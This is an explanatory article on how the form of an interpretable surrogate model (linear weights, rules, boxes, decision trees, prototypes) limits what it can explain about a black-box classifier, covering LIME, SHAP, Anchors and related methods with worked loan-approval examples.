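# How the structure of an interpretable surrogate model limits the explanations it can give

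## What does the choice of a surrogate's structure decide?

Many of the AI systems that sort loan applications or medical scans are too complicated for anyone to read. A neural network may hold millions of numerical weights, and seeing them would not help an applicant understand why the bank refused a loan. One way to explain such a system is to train a second, much simpler model to imitate it, and then read the simpler model. This is called an interpretable surrogate, and it might be a linear formula, a few if-then rules, a decision tree or a short list of typical cases.

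Whoever builds a surrogate chooses its form before fitting it, and that choice partly determines which questions the surrogate can answer. A linear formula has a weight for each feature (each input variable, such as income) but no separate thresholds, so it is more useful for finding out how heavily income counted. A rule has thresholds instead of weights, which makes it more useful to someone who wants to know how low income could safely fall.

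### Black box, surrogate, fidelity

The black box is the system to be explained, treated as a function *f* whose output *f*(*x*) can be observed for any input *x* but whose internal workings are not examined. The surrogate is a function *g* from a hypothesis class, the set of models the designer will accept, such as all linear models or all decision trees of depth three. In *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, Burkart and Huber (2020) write the fitting as an optimisation problem, which is to find the *g* in the class that minimises the average of *S*(*g*(*x*), *f*(*x*)) over a set of inputs, where *S* measures the disagreement between two outputs. The surrogate is therefore fitted to the black box's outputs, right or wrong, whereas ordinary machine learning would use the true answers.

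Fidelity is how often, or how closely, *g* agrees with *f* on a stated set of inputs, and it is easy to mistake for accuracy. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, fitted decision trees to neural networks on four data sets, and the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. On the heart-disease data, the tree's fidelity was 94.1% but its accuracy was only 81.8%. The network misclassified about 15% of those patients, and a tree that imitates the network closely also reproduces its mistakes.

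Extracting trees from neural networks goes back to the 1990s, and LIME, the best-known method for fitting a linear surrogate around a single input, followed in 2016. Engineers use the word "surrogate" differently, to mean a fast emulator of a slow simulation. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that such emulators tend to be black boxes themselves.

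### Everywhere, or near one input

A global surrogate imitates the black box across the whole range of inputs, while a local surrogate imitates it only in a neighbourhood, a distribution of inputs around the input *x* being explained. The usual way to build a local surrogate is to sample inputs near *x*, run the black box on each, optionally give the closer ones more weight, and fit a simple model to the results.

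A surrogate can imitate a black box more easily over a small region than over the whole space. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage, where coverage is the size of the region. In their toy example, a tree with seven leaves matched the black box on 92% of points across the whole space. They argue that over a smaller region, a tree of that size should do at least as well, or a smaller tree should match the black box equally often. If the region is small enough, almost any surrogate will be faithful, but it will be close to useless because it covers so little.

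Coverage affects an explanation's content as well as its quality. The same researchers fitted linear classifiers to one black box around a single point in a two-feature data set, using neighbourhoods of different radii. The weight on one feature was positive in the widest neighbourhood but negative in the narrower ones. A user who is told that "more of this feature favours approval" therefore needs to know the region where the claim holds, but explanations of this kind don't always mention it.

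### Language bias

Language bias is the tendency of a hypothesis class to favour what its form can express briefly. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least five of ten conditions, such as having a steady job or no missed payments. A short points formula can express this policy by giving one point for each condition met and approving anyone with at least five points. If rules can only join conditions with "and", the same policy needs a separate rule for every group of five conditions, or 252 rules in total.

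Several earlier algorithms by other researchers extracted only "and" rules from networks. Craven and Shavlik's previous work had shown that such algorithms typically produce rule sets far too complex to understand. Their new algorithm, TREPAN, let each test in the tree check whether at least *m* out of *n* conditions hold, so a short tree could express more. None of their extracted trees needed more than about a dozen tests on average.

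Machine-learning textbooks use the term "language bias" more narrowly. In *Hypothesis space*, Blockeel uses it to describe which functions a language can express, regardless of how long the expression is. By that standard, decision trees and rule sets have essentially the same bias, since either can represent any Boolean function (any function from yes/no inputs to a yes/no output). Burkart and Huber state that every tree can become a set of rules "but not vice versa", which looks wrong for Boolean functions. They may have been thinking of rules that overlap or contradict each other, where it is unclear what function the rules define.

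The textbook sense is too broad for explanation, because people can't read a tree with ten thousand leaves. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, observes that a tree with no size limit can fit any finite data set perfectly, and concludes that only small trees count as interpretable. Designers therefore cap the size, which excludes any policy the class can't express within the cap. For example, a limit of twenty "and" rules excludes the five-of-ten policy. The best available surrogate will then only approximate the policy, and its explanations will describe that approximation.

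The bias also includes the features a surrogate may use and the order in which an algorithm searches the class. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, count the permitted features as part of representational bias, which defines the hypotheses that exist. If the designer leaves out an applicant's postcode, no explanation can include it, even if the black box relies on it heavily. They call the search order procedural bias. An algorithm might, for instance, try simple hypotheses before complicated ones. Two people who choose the same class can therefore get different surrogates because their algorithms search it differently.

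*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats explanations in general as surrogate models, gives a reason to doubt that a designer can avoid these limits by choosing a very rich class. An explanation can fail because even the best member of the class fits the system badly, or because several incompatible members fit equally well and the choice among them is arbitrary. Enlarging the class helps with the first problem but tends to make the second worse, and no choice of class removes both problems for every system. The paper recommends declaring the questions asked, the class and the error measure, so that readers can see which restrictions were assumptions.

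### The record, the surrogate, the explanation and the interface

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things that people often call "the explanation" of an AI system. The distinction is part of a scheme for maintaining one surrogate for as long as the system is in use.

The record is the list of inputs that somebody has tried, with the black box's outputs. It holds facts about *f*, but only at those inputs. The surrogate extends the record to untried inputs, where it can be wrong. An explanation is something extracted from the surrogate to answer a question about it, such as one path through a tree or a pair of weights. Burkart and Huber call the procedure that extracts it an "explanator" and hold that even readable models need one. This seems right, because a tree with thirty leaves is readable but doesn't by itself answer an applicant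 who wants to know about her own loan. An interface is a procedure that takes the surrogate and a user's question and returns an answer in the requested form. It may reorganise what the surrogate contains or add background that the user needs.

Müller and colleagues built an example around abalone, a shellfish whose age affects its price. Their black box is a neural network that sorts the animals into three classes. For each animal, the record holds seven measurements, the network's output, and LIME scores for how much each measurement mattered. The surrogate is a collection of boxes, which are rules that each bound some features by intervals and assign one output to every input inside them. The fitting procedure must keep the boxes in agreement with every entry in the record, a stricter requirement than is usual for surrogates. But the network's validation accuracy was 0.64, so the boxes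 reproduce a classifier that is wrong about a third of the time. Müller and colleagues claim nothing about inputs outside the record.

The gap between surrogate and black box causes the most trouble, since an explanation can be provably correct about the surrogate *g* and false about the black box *f*. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) describes an efficient method whose explanations come with a logical guarantee over every possible input, but the guarantee applies to the surrogate, in this case a decision tree. Whether such guarantees carry over to the black box must be tested empirically. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) noted that past work had not shown in practice that formal explanations computed for a surrogate are accurate enough for the complex model it approximates.

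### What a user may want to know

Different people bring different questions to the same system. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, give the case of a refused loan. The customer may want to know how her situation differs from that of similar customers who got one, while a regulator may be looking for signs of discrimination. On the abalone farm, a worker may ask why a batch isn't ready for harvest and what would flip the verdict. Five questions about a single output cover most of this ground, and each has its own form of answer:

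- Why this output? A sufficient reason (also known as an abductive explanation) is a minimal set of features whose present values guarantee the output, whatever the other features are.
- Why not another output? A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing their values can change the output. A counterfactual is more specific: it is one altered input that receives a different output.
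- How much did each feature matter? A feature attribution gives a number for each feature, its contribution to the output.
- What could change without effect? The answer is a region around the input, and a box is the simplest kind.
- Which known case is this like? The answer is a prototype, a stored example that stands for a class or region.

An answer to one of these questions is often a poor answer to another. For example, if income contributed twice as much as savings to a loan approval, it doesn't follow that the applicant would still have been approved without her savings.

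### Three small black boxes

Two features are enough to show most of the differences. Let an applicant's income and savings each run from 0 to 1, with applicants spread uniformly over the square that the two features span. One applicant has income 0.8 and savings 0.6, or (0.8, 0.6) for short. Three black boxes might judge her:

- The sum rule approves if income plus savings is at least 1.
- The both rule approves if income and savings are each at least 0.5.
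- The exactly-one rule approves if exactly one of the two is at least 0.5.

The sum rule and the both rule approve her. The exactly-one rule turns her down, because both of her figures clear 0.5.

Under the sum rule, extra income makes up for missing savings, but under the both rule it never does. Under the exactly-one rule, raising income past 0.5 gets the loan approved for someone with low savings and denied for someone with high savings. A bank would be unlikely to use this rule, but it is about the smallest case in which the direction of one feature's effect depends on another feature.

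The sum rule and the exactly-one rule each approve half of all applicants, and the both rule approves a quarter. These rates affect how fidelity figures should be read, because a surrogate that rejects everybody matches the both rule on 75% of applicants while explaining nothing about it. Räz notes that such constant models are the only functions that linear models and decision trees have in common.

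### Which form answers which question

Outside that overlap, the classes give different kinds of explanation. A linear model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and the same change in a feature has the same effect on the sum everywhere. Surrogate methods that report importance therefore take it from the coefficients, as *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) describes. A tree divides the inputs into regions with one output each, and Räz points out that knowing its behaviour in one region gives no information about the next. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule that covers every input in that leaf, so trees and boxes can be used to answer similar questions. Prototypes explain an output by the input's resemblance to them, but don't show which features made that resemblance matter.

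In the table, an answer is direct if a user can read it off the surrogate's own parts. A dash means the answer requires further calculation or information the surrogate doesn't contain. Every entry is about the surrogate *g*. Reasons from boxes and trees guarantee *g*'s output, but they may not be minimal, since some of their conditions may be unnecessary.

| Surrogate | Why this output? | Why not another? | How much did each feature matter? | What could change without effect? | Which known case is this like? |
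|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | – | – | Yes: each weight times the feature's value | – | – |
| Boxes | Yes: the bounds of the box around the input | – | – | Yes: any move inside the box | – |
| Decision tree | Yes: the tests on the path to the leaf | In part: the test where the path turned away from the other output | – | Yes: any move that stays in the leaf | – |
| Prototypes | In part: resemblance to a stored case | In part: the nearest stored case with the other output | – | – | Yes: the nearest prototype |

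## What can a linear surrogate explain?

In a linear surrogate, the sign of a weight shows which way the feature pushes the output, and its size shows how strongly. The ratio of two weights shows how much of one feature offsets a change in the other. If income has a weight of 2 and savings a weight of 1, gaining one unit of income offsets the loss of two units of savings. The formula can't represent that income only helps people who also have savings, or that income stops mattering past some level. It also doesn't show which inputs the weights hold for.

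### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Suppose a classifier labels a forum post as being about atheism, and a user wants to know which words led to that. LIME takes six steps:

1. Describe the post in interpretable features, which for text are the words it contains. A feature is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is absent, so the original post is all ones.
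2. Perturb the post by deleting random words, and repeat this thousands of times.
3. Query the black box on every altered post and record the probability it gives to "atheism".
4. Weight each altered post by its closeness to the original, using exp(−*D*²/*σ*²). Here *D* is the distance between the two posts, and *σ*, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weights fall off.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded probabilities by minimising the weighted sum of squared errors, with at most *K* non-zero weights. Finding the best *K* features exactly is too slow, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a kind of regression that drives weak weights to zero, and then refits by least squares.
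6. Read off the *K* weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues used a linear surrogate to explain a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one post included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A short list of weighted features is good at exposing this sort of problem because the user only has to notice a feature that shouldn't affect the prediction.

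Ribeiro and colleagues also ran LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten features per input, so they knew which features mattered. They report that LIME found more than 90% of these features on two sets of product reviews. This is decent evidence that LIME finds the right features, but the experiment didn't test whether the sizes of the weights are right.

### The three lending rules as weights

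The sum rule is easy for a linear surrogate to explain because its score, income plus savings minus 1, is already linear. The applicant at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.4, while someone at the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), scores 0. Relative to that baseline, her income contributes +0.3 and her savings +0.1, which add up to her whole score.

The both rule approves a square corner, which a straight line can't match. Among lines of slope minus one, which treat income and savings alike, the best is income + savings = 4/3. It wrongly refuses a triangle of applicants inside the corner (1/18 of everyone) and wrongly approves two smaller triangles outside it (1/72 each), so it disagrees with the both rule on 1/12 of applicants. Its fidelity is 92%, compared with 75% for rejecting everybody. But the line implies that an income of 0.95 can make up for savings of 0.4, when under the both rule no income is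 high enough.

A linear surrogate can't capture the exactly-one rule at all. The rule approves half of the applicants at every income level, so giving income a nonzero weight doesn't improve the fit. The same is true of savings. Least squares therefore gives both features a weight of zero and predicts 0.5 for everybody. A user would conclude that neither feature matters, although together they determine every decision.

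The table shows how the least-squares weights for income and savings, in that order, change with the neighbourhood when the black box returns only 1 for approval or 0 for refusal.

| Neighbourhood | Sum rule | Both rule | Exactly-one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0, 0 |
| Income and savings each within 0.2 of hers | 0, 0 | 0, 2.8 | 0, −2.8 |
| Each within less than 0.1 of hers | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

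Her savings are 0.1 above the threshold of 0.5. In any neighbourhood narrower than that, every sample gets the same decision as she does, so the surrogate's weights are all zero. The 0.2 neighbourhood crosses the savings threshold but not the income threshold, so only savings get a nonzero weight. This is useful under the exactly-one rule because it shows that lower savings would get her the loan. Under the both rule it is misleading about income, which looks irrelevant even though she would lose the loan if her income fell below 0.5. Every entry is still the best linear fit to its neighbourhood.

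Some of these problems disappear if the black box outputs a score as well as a decision. A linear surrogate fitted to the sum rule's score has weights of 1 and 1 in every neighbourhood, however narrow.

### Eight methods, one definition

LIME is one of many feature-attribution methods. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight of them do the same job, which they call local function approximation. Given an input *x*₀, a class *G* of readable models, a neighbourhood *Z* and a loss *ℓ*, the explanation is the member of *G* with the lowest average loss over the neighbourhood:

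*g*\* = argmin over *g* in *G* of E[*ℓ*(*f*, *g*, *x*₀, *ξ*)], with *ξ* drawn from *Z*

Here *ξ* is random noise that perturbs *x*₀ by addition or multiplication. A loss is valid only if its average is zero exactly when *f* and *g* agree on every perturbed input.

In all eight methods, *G* is the class of linear models. Some use gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly, and people usually describe these methods without mentioning sampling. They meet the definition by using a "gradient matching" loss, which compares the slopes of *f* and *g*, whereas squared error compares their outputs.

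| Method | Inputs on which it compares *f* and *g* | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | *x*₀ plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | *x*₀ plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Vanilla Gradients | *x*₀ plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | *x*₀ scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | *x*₀ scaled by a factor that approaches 1 | Gradient matching |
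| LIME | *x*₀ with random features set to zero, closer inputs counting more | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | *x*₀ with random features set to zero, under a different weighting | Squared error |
| Occlusion | *x*₀ with one feature set to zero | Squared error on the change in output |

The definition doesn't cover every attribution method. Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, for example, both of which are popular for neural networks.

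They also propose a sanity check called model recovery. If *f* is in the class *G*, the method should return *f* for some setting of the noise. With linear models trained on World Health Organization life-expectancy data, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients passed. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input failed because they returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For the sum rule's score, the methods that passed would give the applicant weights of 1 and 1, while those that failed would give 0.8 and 0.6 if zero stands for a missing feature.

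This failure seems fairly harmless for a linear *f*, since anyone who knows the input can divide by it, and Han and colleagues note that a small change to the loss repairs it. A more serious case is a black box that oscillates. Methods that switch features on and off evaluate the black box at only two values of each feature, its actual value and zero, so if the output is the same at both, they miss all the variation in between.

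### SHAP as a weighted linear fit

KernelSHAP's weighting comes from game theory. Shapley values divide a team's winnings by giving each player the average amount they add across all the orders in which the players could join. Lundberg and Lee applied Shapley values to features in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and found that a regression like LIME's produces the same values if it uses the right weights.

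*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) sets out the regression. For every subset *S* of the *d* features, let *v*(*S*) be the black box's output when only those features are known. Then fit an additive formula, a constant plus one number for each feature in *S*, to all the values *v*(*S*). A subset of size *s* gets the weight

(*d* − 1) / (C(*d*, *s*) × *s* × (*d* − *s*)),

where C(*d*, *s*) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the formula must match *f* exactly at those two. The attributions therefore always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline. There are 2^*d* subsets, and *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out that the regression is only guaranteed to return exact Shapley values when it uses all of them. In practice KernelSHAP samples.

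This gives a different answer from ordinary least squares under the exactly-one rule. The average applicant has a 0.5 chance of approval. Knowing only this applicant's income, or only her savings, leaves the chance at 0.5, but knowing both lowers it to 0. The attributions have to add up to −0.5, so each feature gets −0.25. That is better than two zeros because it shows that the features matter, but it suggests that her income and her savings each counted against her separately. If she acted on that and let both fall below 0.5, she would be refused again.

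LIME and KernelSHAP can disagree even on the same altered inputs. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that LIME's weighting and the Shapley weighting divide non-linear effects among the features quite differently. If the black box is additive over the features being switched on and off, the weighting makes no difference, because one formula fits every subset exactly. So if both methods use the same features and baseline, with enough samples and no limit on the number of weights, a disagreement between them indicates an interaction that neither can express.

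The baseline also matters. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. One contested choice is what "unknown" means in *v*(*S*). A method can fill in the missing features from the whole population, or only from people whose known features resemble the applicant's. They note that the two choices give the same result only when the features are independent, which income and savings rarely are.

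### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let *d*(*f*, *G*) be the worst-case loss of the best model in *G* over all inputs, so it is large when no readable model can match *f* everywhere. Then for any explanation *g*\*, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood of *x*₀ where the largest loss of *g*\* is at least *d*(*f*, *G*).

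We can prove this by drawing the second neighbourhood from the straight line between *x*₀ and the input where *g*\* does worst. The largest loss on that line is then the largest loss of *g*\* anywhere, which is at least that of the best model in the class. For example, under the both rule, the surrogate "approve everyone" is perfect within 0.1 of the applicant but wrong along most of the line from her to somebody with no income and no savings.

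The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Its second neighbourhood may cover the whole input space, and a single point there where the explanation does badly is enough to satisfy the theorem. An explanation could therefore still do well in every small neighbourhood of *x*₀. The theorem does support Han and colleagues' advice to state the neighbourhood before asking which explanation is best.

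In their experiments, they perturbed the features that each method ranked as least important for a neural network and measured how much the output changed. A smaller change indicates a better ranking. When the test set features to zero, the methods that scale features or switch them off did best. When it added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. The choice of perturbation therefore partly determines which explanation method scores highest.

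### The choice of interpretable features

LIME's surrogate *g* takes the zeros and ones from the first step as input, while the black box *f* may take pixels or incomes. Han and colleagues say that this isn't true function approximation when the black box has continuous inputs, because *f* and *g* must share a domain to be compared. *g* makes the same prediction for all inputs with the same pattern of zeros and ones, even if *f*'s predictions for them differ.

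Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged a related limit. For images, LIME's features are patches that are either shown or greyed out. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no set of patches can explain that, because the tone is in all of them.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, argue that the interpretable features define the question an explanation answers. They show how much the method of hiding image patches matters, using a photograph that a neural network classified as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. LIME hides a patch by painting it in its own average colour. With all patches but one hidden this way, the network still gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%, presumably because enough of the outline survived. When the patches were painted black instead, the probability fell to 9%. Weights computed with average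 colours measure the effect of blurring a patch, and a user who reads them as the effect of removing it will underestimate how much the patches matter.

For tables of numbers, LIME by default cuts each feature into four bins with equal shares of the data. The interpretable feature is 1 if a sample falls in the same bin as the input being explained, and 0 otherwise. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived an exact formula for the weights this produces with many samples. When the bandwidth is large, the weight of a feature is

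*p*/(*p* − 1) × (average of *f* over samples in the input's bin − average of *f* over all samples),

where *p* is the number of bins. Some of what follows is reassuring. Features that the black box ignores get a weight of zero, and for a linear black box each weight is proportional to the true one.

However, LIME's weights can be out of proportion to the features' contributions, because LIME gives the same weights to everyone in the same pair of bins. For the sum rule's score, the applicant at (0.8, 0.6) gets 1/2 for income and 1/6 for savings, which happens to match the three-to-one ratio of the contributions, +0.3 and +0.1. Someone at (0.95, 0.51) gets the same weights, although her contributions against the same baseline are +0.45 and +0.01. With five bins instead of four, anyone with savings between 0.4 and 0.6 gets a weight of zero for savings, because the middle bin's average equals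 the overall average. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this in a ten-feature linear model, where going from four bins to five brought every weight close to zero.

Because binning changes the surrogate's inputs, a linear surrogate can also fail on a linear black box. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) analysed a slightly simplified version of LIME and found that, even when *f* is linear, the surrogate's error at the input is generally bounded away from zero, however many samples are used.

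### Where the samples fall

According to Garreau and von Luxburg, who followed the released code closely, the default version of LIME for tabular data samples across the whole range of the data. It picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from that bin. Only the weighting makes the fit local, and a sample's weight depends on how many of its features fall outside the input's bins, regardless of how far outside they are. People often describe LIME as sampling around the input, as Poyiadzi and colleagues do in their comparison of six local surrogate methods, but that description doesn't fit the default tabular version.

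LIME can give a feature weight even where the black box is locally flat. Under the both rule, no change in income would get a loan for someone with income 0.8 and savings 0.1, but LIME would give income a weight of about 1/3, because people with high incomes get approved more often overall. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same artefact in decision trees, and expect it to be less visible when there are many features.

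Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion by experiment in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. They used LIME to explain three predictions of a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on a data set shaped like two interlocking half-moons. The forest's boundary ran in different directions near the three points, but LIME's lines had similar slopes and tended to follow the boundary's overall shape.

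The evidence is mixed on whether narrowing the bandwidth, so that distant samples count for less, helps. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that the surrogate's weights all shrink to zero as the bandwidth does, and that a weight can switch from positive to negative along the way. They recommend large bandwidths, which give up much of the locality LIME was supposed to provide. Laugel and colleagues tuned the bandwidth for each data set and usually gained only a little. Their local fidelity score rose from 0.67 to 0.70 on credit data and fell from 0.85 to 0.83 on tennis data.

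Moving the samples helped more. Laugel and colleagues' own method searches outwards from the input until the black box's prediction changes, then samples evenly in a ball around that point. It scored 0.85 on the credit data and 0.98 on the tennis data. They designed both the method and the score, but the gains look large enough to take seriously. For the applicant under the both rule, the method would sample around (0.8, 0.5) and put all the weight on savings. That correctly describes the nearest way to lose the loan but leaves out the other way, through income.

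Poyiadzi and colleagues ran LIME and KernelSHAP with default settings on the same prediction about a person in a census data set and got conflicting explanations. Neither explanation included anything that would help a user decide which to believe.

### Adding interaction terms

One reply to all this is that the surrogate doesn't have to be so simple. A linear model can include products of features, and a single product is enough for the exactly-one rule. The least-squares fit becomes

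0.5 − 4.5 × (income − 0.5) × (savings − 0.5),

which is above 0.5 exactly when one figure is above 0.5 and the other is below. Read as a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5, it goes from useless to perfect. The both rule needs a different addition. If the surrogate gets two yes/no features, "income is at least 0.5" and "savings are at least 0.5", their product is 1 for exactly the people the rule approves.

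Adding products of features makes the surrogate harder to read. Ten features have 45 pairs and twenty have 190, before counting any triples, and Ribeiro and colleagues doubted that users could follow even a plain linear model with hundreds of weights. With a product in the model, a feature's own weight also no longer gives its whole effect. In the formula above, the effect of more income is −4.5 × (savings − 0.5), which is positive when savings are below 0.5 and negative when they are above it. This accurately describes the exactly-one rule, but it takes some algebra to see that.

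RuleFit, which Sokol and Flach discuss, extracts if-then rules from a random forest and uses them as yes/no features in a linear model. This lets the model express thresholds and combinations of features. Most of the explanation is then in the rules, and the weights only show how to add them up. An applicant may also satisfy several rules at once, so the weight of one rule means little without the others.

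## What can rules, boxes and decision trees explain?

RuleFit puts rules inside a linear formula, but a rule can also explain an output on its own. The box "if income is at least 0.5 and savings are at least 0.5, the bank approves" predicts approval for anyone who meets both thresholds, so it is clear which applicants it covers.

### Precision and coverage

Two numbers measure a rule's quality. Precision is the share of inputs inside the box that get the output the rule predicts, so it is fidelity inside the box. Coverage is the share of all inputs that fall inside the box. Under the sum rule, "approve if income is at least 0.7" has 30% coverage and 85% precision. Adding "and savings are at least 0.3" raises precision to 100% but lowers coverage to 21%.

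Precision is an average, so it doesn't show where the exceptions are. All the exceptions to the shorter rule are people with savings below 0.3. Someone with an income of 0.75 and savings of 0.1 satisfies the rule, but the bank refuses them. A rule is a sufficient condition only if its precision is 100% over every possible input, but researchers usually estimate precision from a sample.

### Anchors

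Two years after LIME, the same three researchers proposed rules as an alternative. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor for an input *x* as a rule *A* that *x* satisfies and for which

P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*)) ≥ *τ*, with *z* drawn from the altered inputs that satisfy *A*.

They set the precision threshold *τ* to 0.95. The search starts with an empty rule, which covers every input. For each condition that *x* meets, it estimates how precise the rule would be with that condition added, by sampling altered inputs and querying the black box. It then adds the best condition and repeats until the rule's precision has reached *τ* with high confidence. This greedy search can't undo a bad choice, so the version in their experiments keeps the ten best candidates at each step and returns the anchor with the highest coverage.

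Suppose the search divides income and savings into four equal bins each, and the applicant is at (0.8, 0.6) under the sum rule. "Income is at least 0.75" has a precision of 87.5%, and "savings are between 0.5 and 0.75" has a precision of 62.5%. The greedy search picks the income condition first. Because that condition's precision is below 95%, the search adds the savings condition. The resulting rule has a precision of 100% but covers only 1/16 of applicants.

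Anchors can express interactions between features, which a plain linear surrogate cannot represent. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model on loans from the Lending Club website. One anchor for this model predicted a bad loan whenever the FICO credit score was 649 or lower. Another predicted a good loan if the score was between 649 and 699 and the loan was between $5,400 and $10,000. The second anchor expresses an interaction because neither condition was enough without the other.

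A study compared anchors with LIME using 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Each student got anchors for one of two data sets, on incomes and reoffending, and LIME for the other. The students first looked at ten predictions by a model and then tried to predict its output on ten new cases. They tried again on new cases after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing two. They could answer "I don't know". In a separate task, the students tried to predict a model's answers to questions about two images.

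In the table, precision is the share of the students' answers that were correct, and coverage is the share of cases they chose to answer.

| Task | Precision: LIME, anchors | Coverage: LIME, anchors | Seconds per prediction: LIME, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 68.3%, 100% | 89.2%, 43.1% | 28.5, 13.0 |
| Income, two explanations | 89.9%, 87.4% | 78.5%, 62.3% | 37.8, 10.5 |
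| Reoffending, one explanation | 98.1%, 97.8% | 55.4%, 24.6% | 24.6, 14.4 |
| Reoffending, two explanations | 72.9%, 95.8% | 63.1%, 45.4% | 24.4, 19.2 |
| First image | 57.5%, 93.0% | 71.5%, 31.9% | 8.6, 5.4 |
| Second image | 76.3%, 98.9% | 54.2%, 27.3% | 11.1, 3.7 |

Students using anchors were faster in every comparison and usually more precise, though LIME was slightly ahead on precision in two comparisons. But students answered far fewer cases with anchors. With one explanation of the income model, students using LIME got roughly 61% of all cases right and 28% wrong, while students using anchors got 43% right and none wrong. Anchors seem to have helped mainly by making it clear when an explanation didn't apply. The study was small, so the narrow differences are weak evidence.

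A single anchor tends to cover a small share of the data. Across three data sets and three kinds of model, average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%. Ten anchors chosen to complement each other, however, covered about half of the reoffending data.

Anchors also get long near a decision boundary. In one case, a model predicted with a probability of only 0.57 that a man earned over $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, race and occupation. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that LIME may be more useful in cases like this.

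### Boxes as "even if" statements

Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023) object in *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* that the search behind Anchors has too few boxes to choose from. The search either fixes a feature at the input's value (or bin) or leaves it free. In the worked example, the anchor covered 1/16 of applicants, although the box where both features are at least 0.5 covers 1/4 and is just as precise.

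Their alternative, the interpretable regional descriptor, is the largest box around the input in which the output stays the same. Formally, it is the box *B* that solves

maximise coverage(*B*), subject to precision(*B*) = 1 and *x* in *B*.

The user decides what counts as "the same". For example, any predicted probability of default between 30% and 60% could count as moderate risk.

In their example, a 22-year-old woman asks for €4,000 to buy a car. The model rates her as a moderate risk and the bank turns her down. The box around her allows any level of savings, a skilled or highly skilled job, and a little or moderate balance in her checking account. It can be read as a set of "even if" statements, such as "even if she had more savings and a better job, the rating would be the same." It also shows that she has a safety margin, because a smaller checking balance wouldn't move her into high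 risk. The "even if" statements justify the decision only to someone who already knows that more savings normally lower the risk.

A box is maximal if extending any side would take in points with a different output. Dandl and colleagues prove that a feature the model ignores always spans its full range in a maximal box. They also prove that if a box's precision is 1, a feature that could change the output on its own never spans its full range. The woman's savings span their full range, so no change in savings alone would alter her rating.

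A narrow range is harder to interpret. The box limits her age to between 19 and 22, but Dandl and colleagues also report that her age alone could vary from 19 to 75 without changing the rating. The range is narrow because the box lets all the other features vary at the same time.

Finding the largest box is computationally hard, so they adapted three existing search methods. MaxBox and PRIM start with a large box and shrink it, while MAIRE starts with a small one and grows it. They compared these methods with Anchors on six data sets, using four models and five inputs for each. They report that all three had higher precision and coverage than Anchors. In their significance tests on the training data, the improvement in precision was significant for all three methods, but none had significantly higher coverage.

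Many of the boxes also weren't maximal. MaxBox's were maximal 60% of the time when checked against the training data, but only 6% of the time against newly sampled inputs. A repair step that trims and extends the boxes raised the 6% to 41%, but it also raised the average number of queries to the model from 184 to about 56,000. So in practice, a narrow range doesn't reliably show that the model uses the feature at all.

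### Building a whole surrogate from boxes

A box around one input explains one output, so a surrogate for the whole black box needs many boxes. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, build them from feature attributions. Their algorithm goes through the classes one at a time and takes four steps for each:

1. Run a method such as LIME or KernelSHAP on every sample that the black box puts in this class, and note which features receive more than 1% of the total attribution.
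2. Find the sets of features that are important together in at least 1% of these samples. Keep only the closed sets, meaning those that would lose some of their supporting samples if any feature were added. This avoids listing a huge number of redundant subsets.
3. For each set, draw the smallest box around the supporting samples, with limits only on the features in the set. If samples from other classes fall inside, use a decision tree to split the box.
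4. Choose a small number of boxes that together cover the samples in the class.

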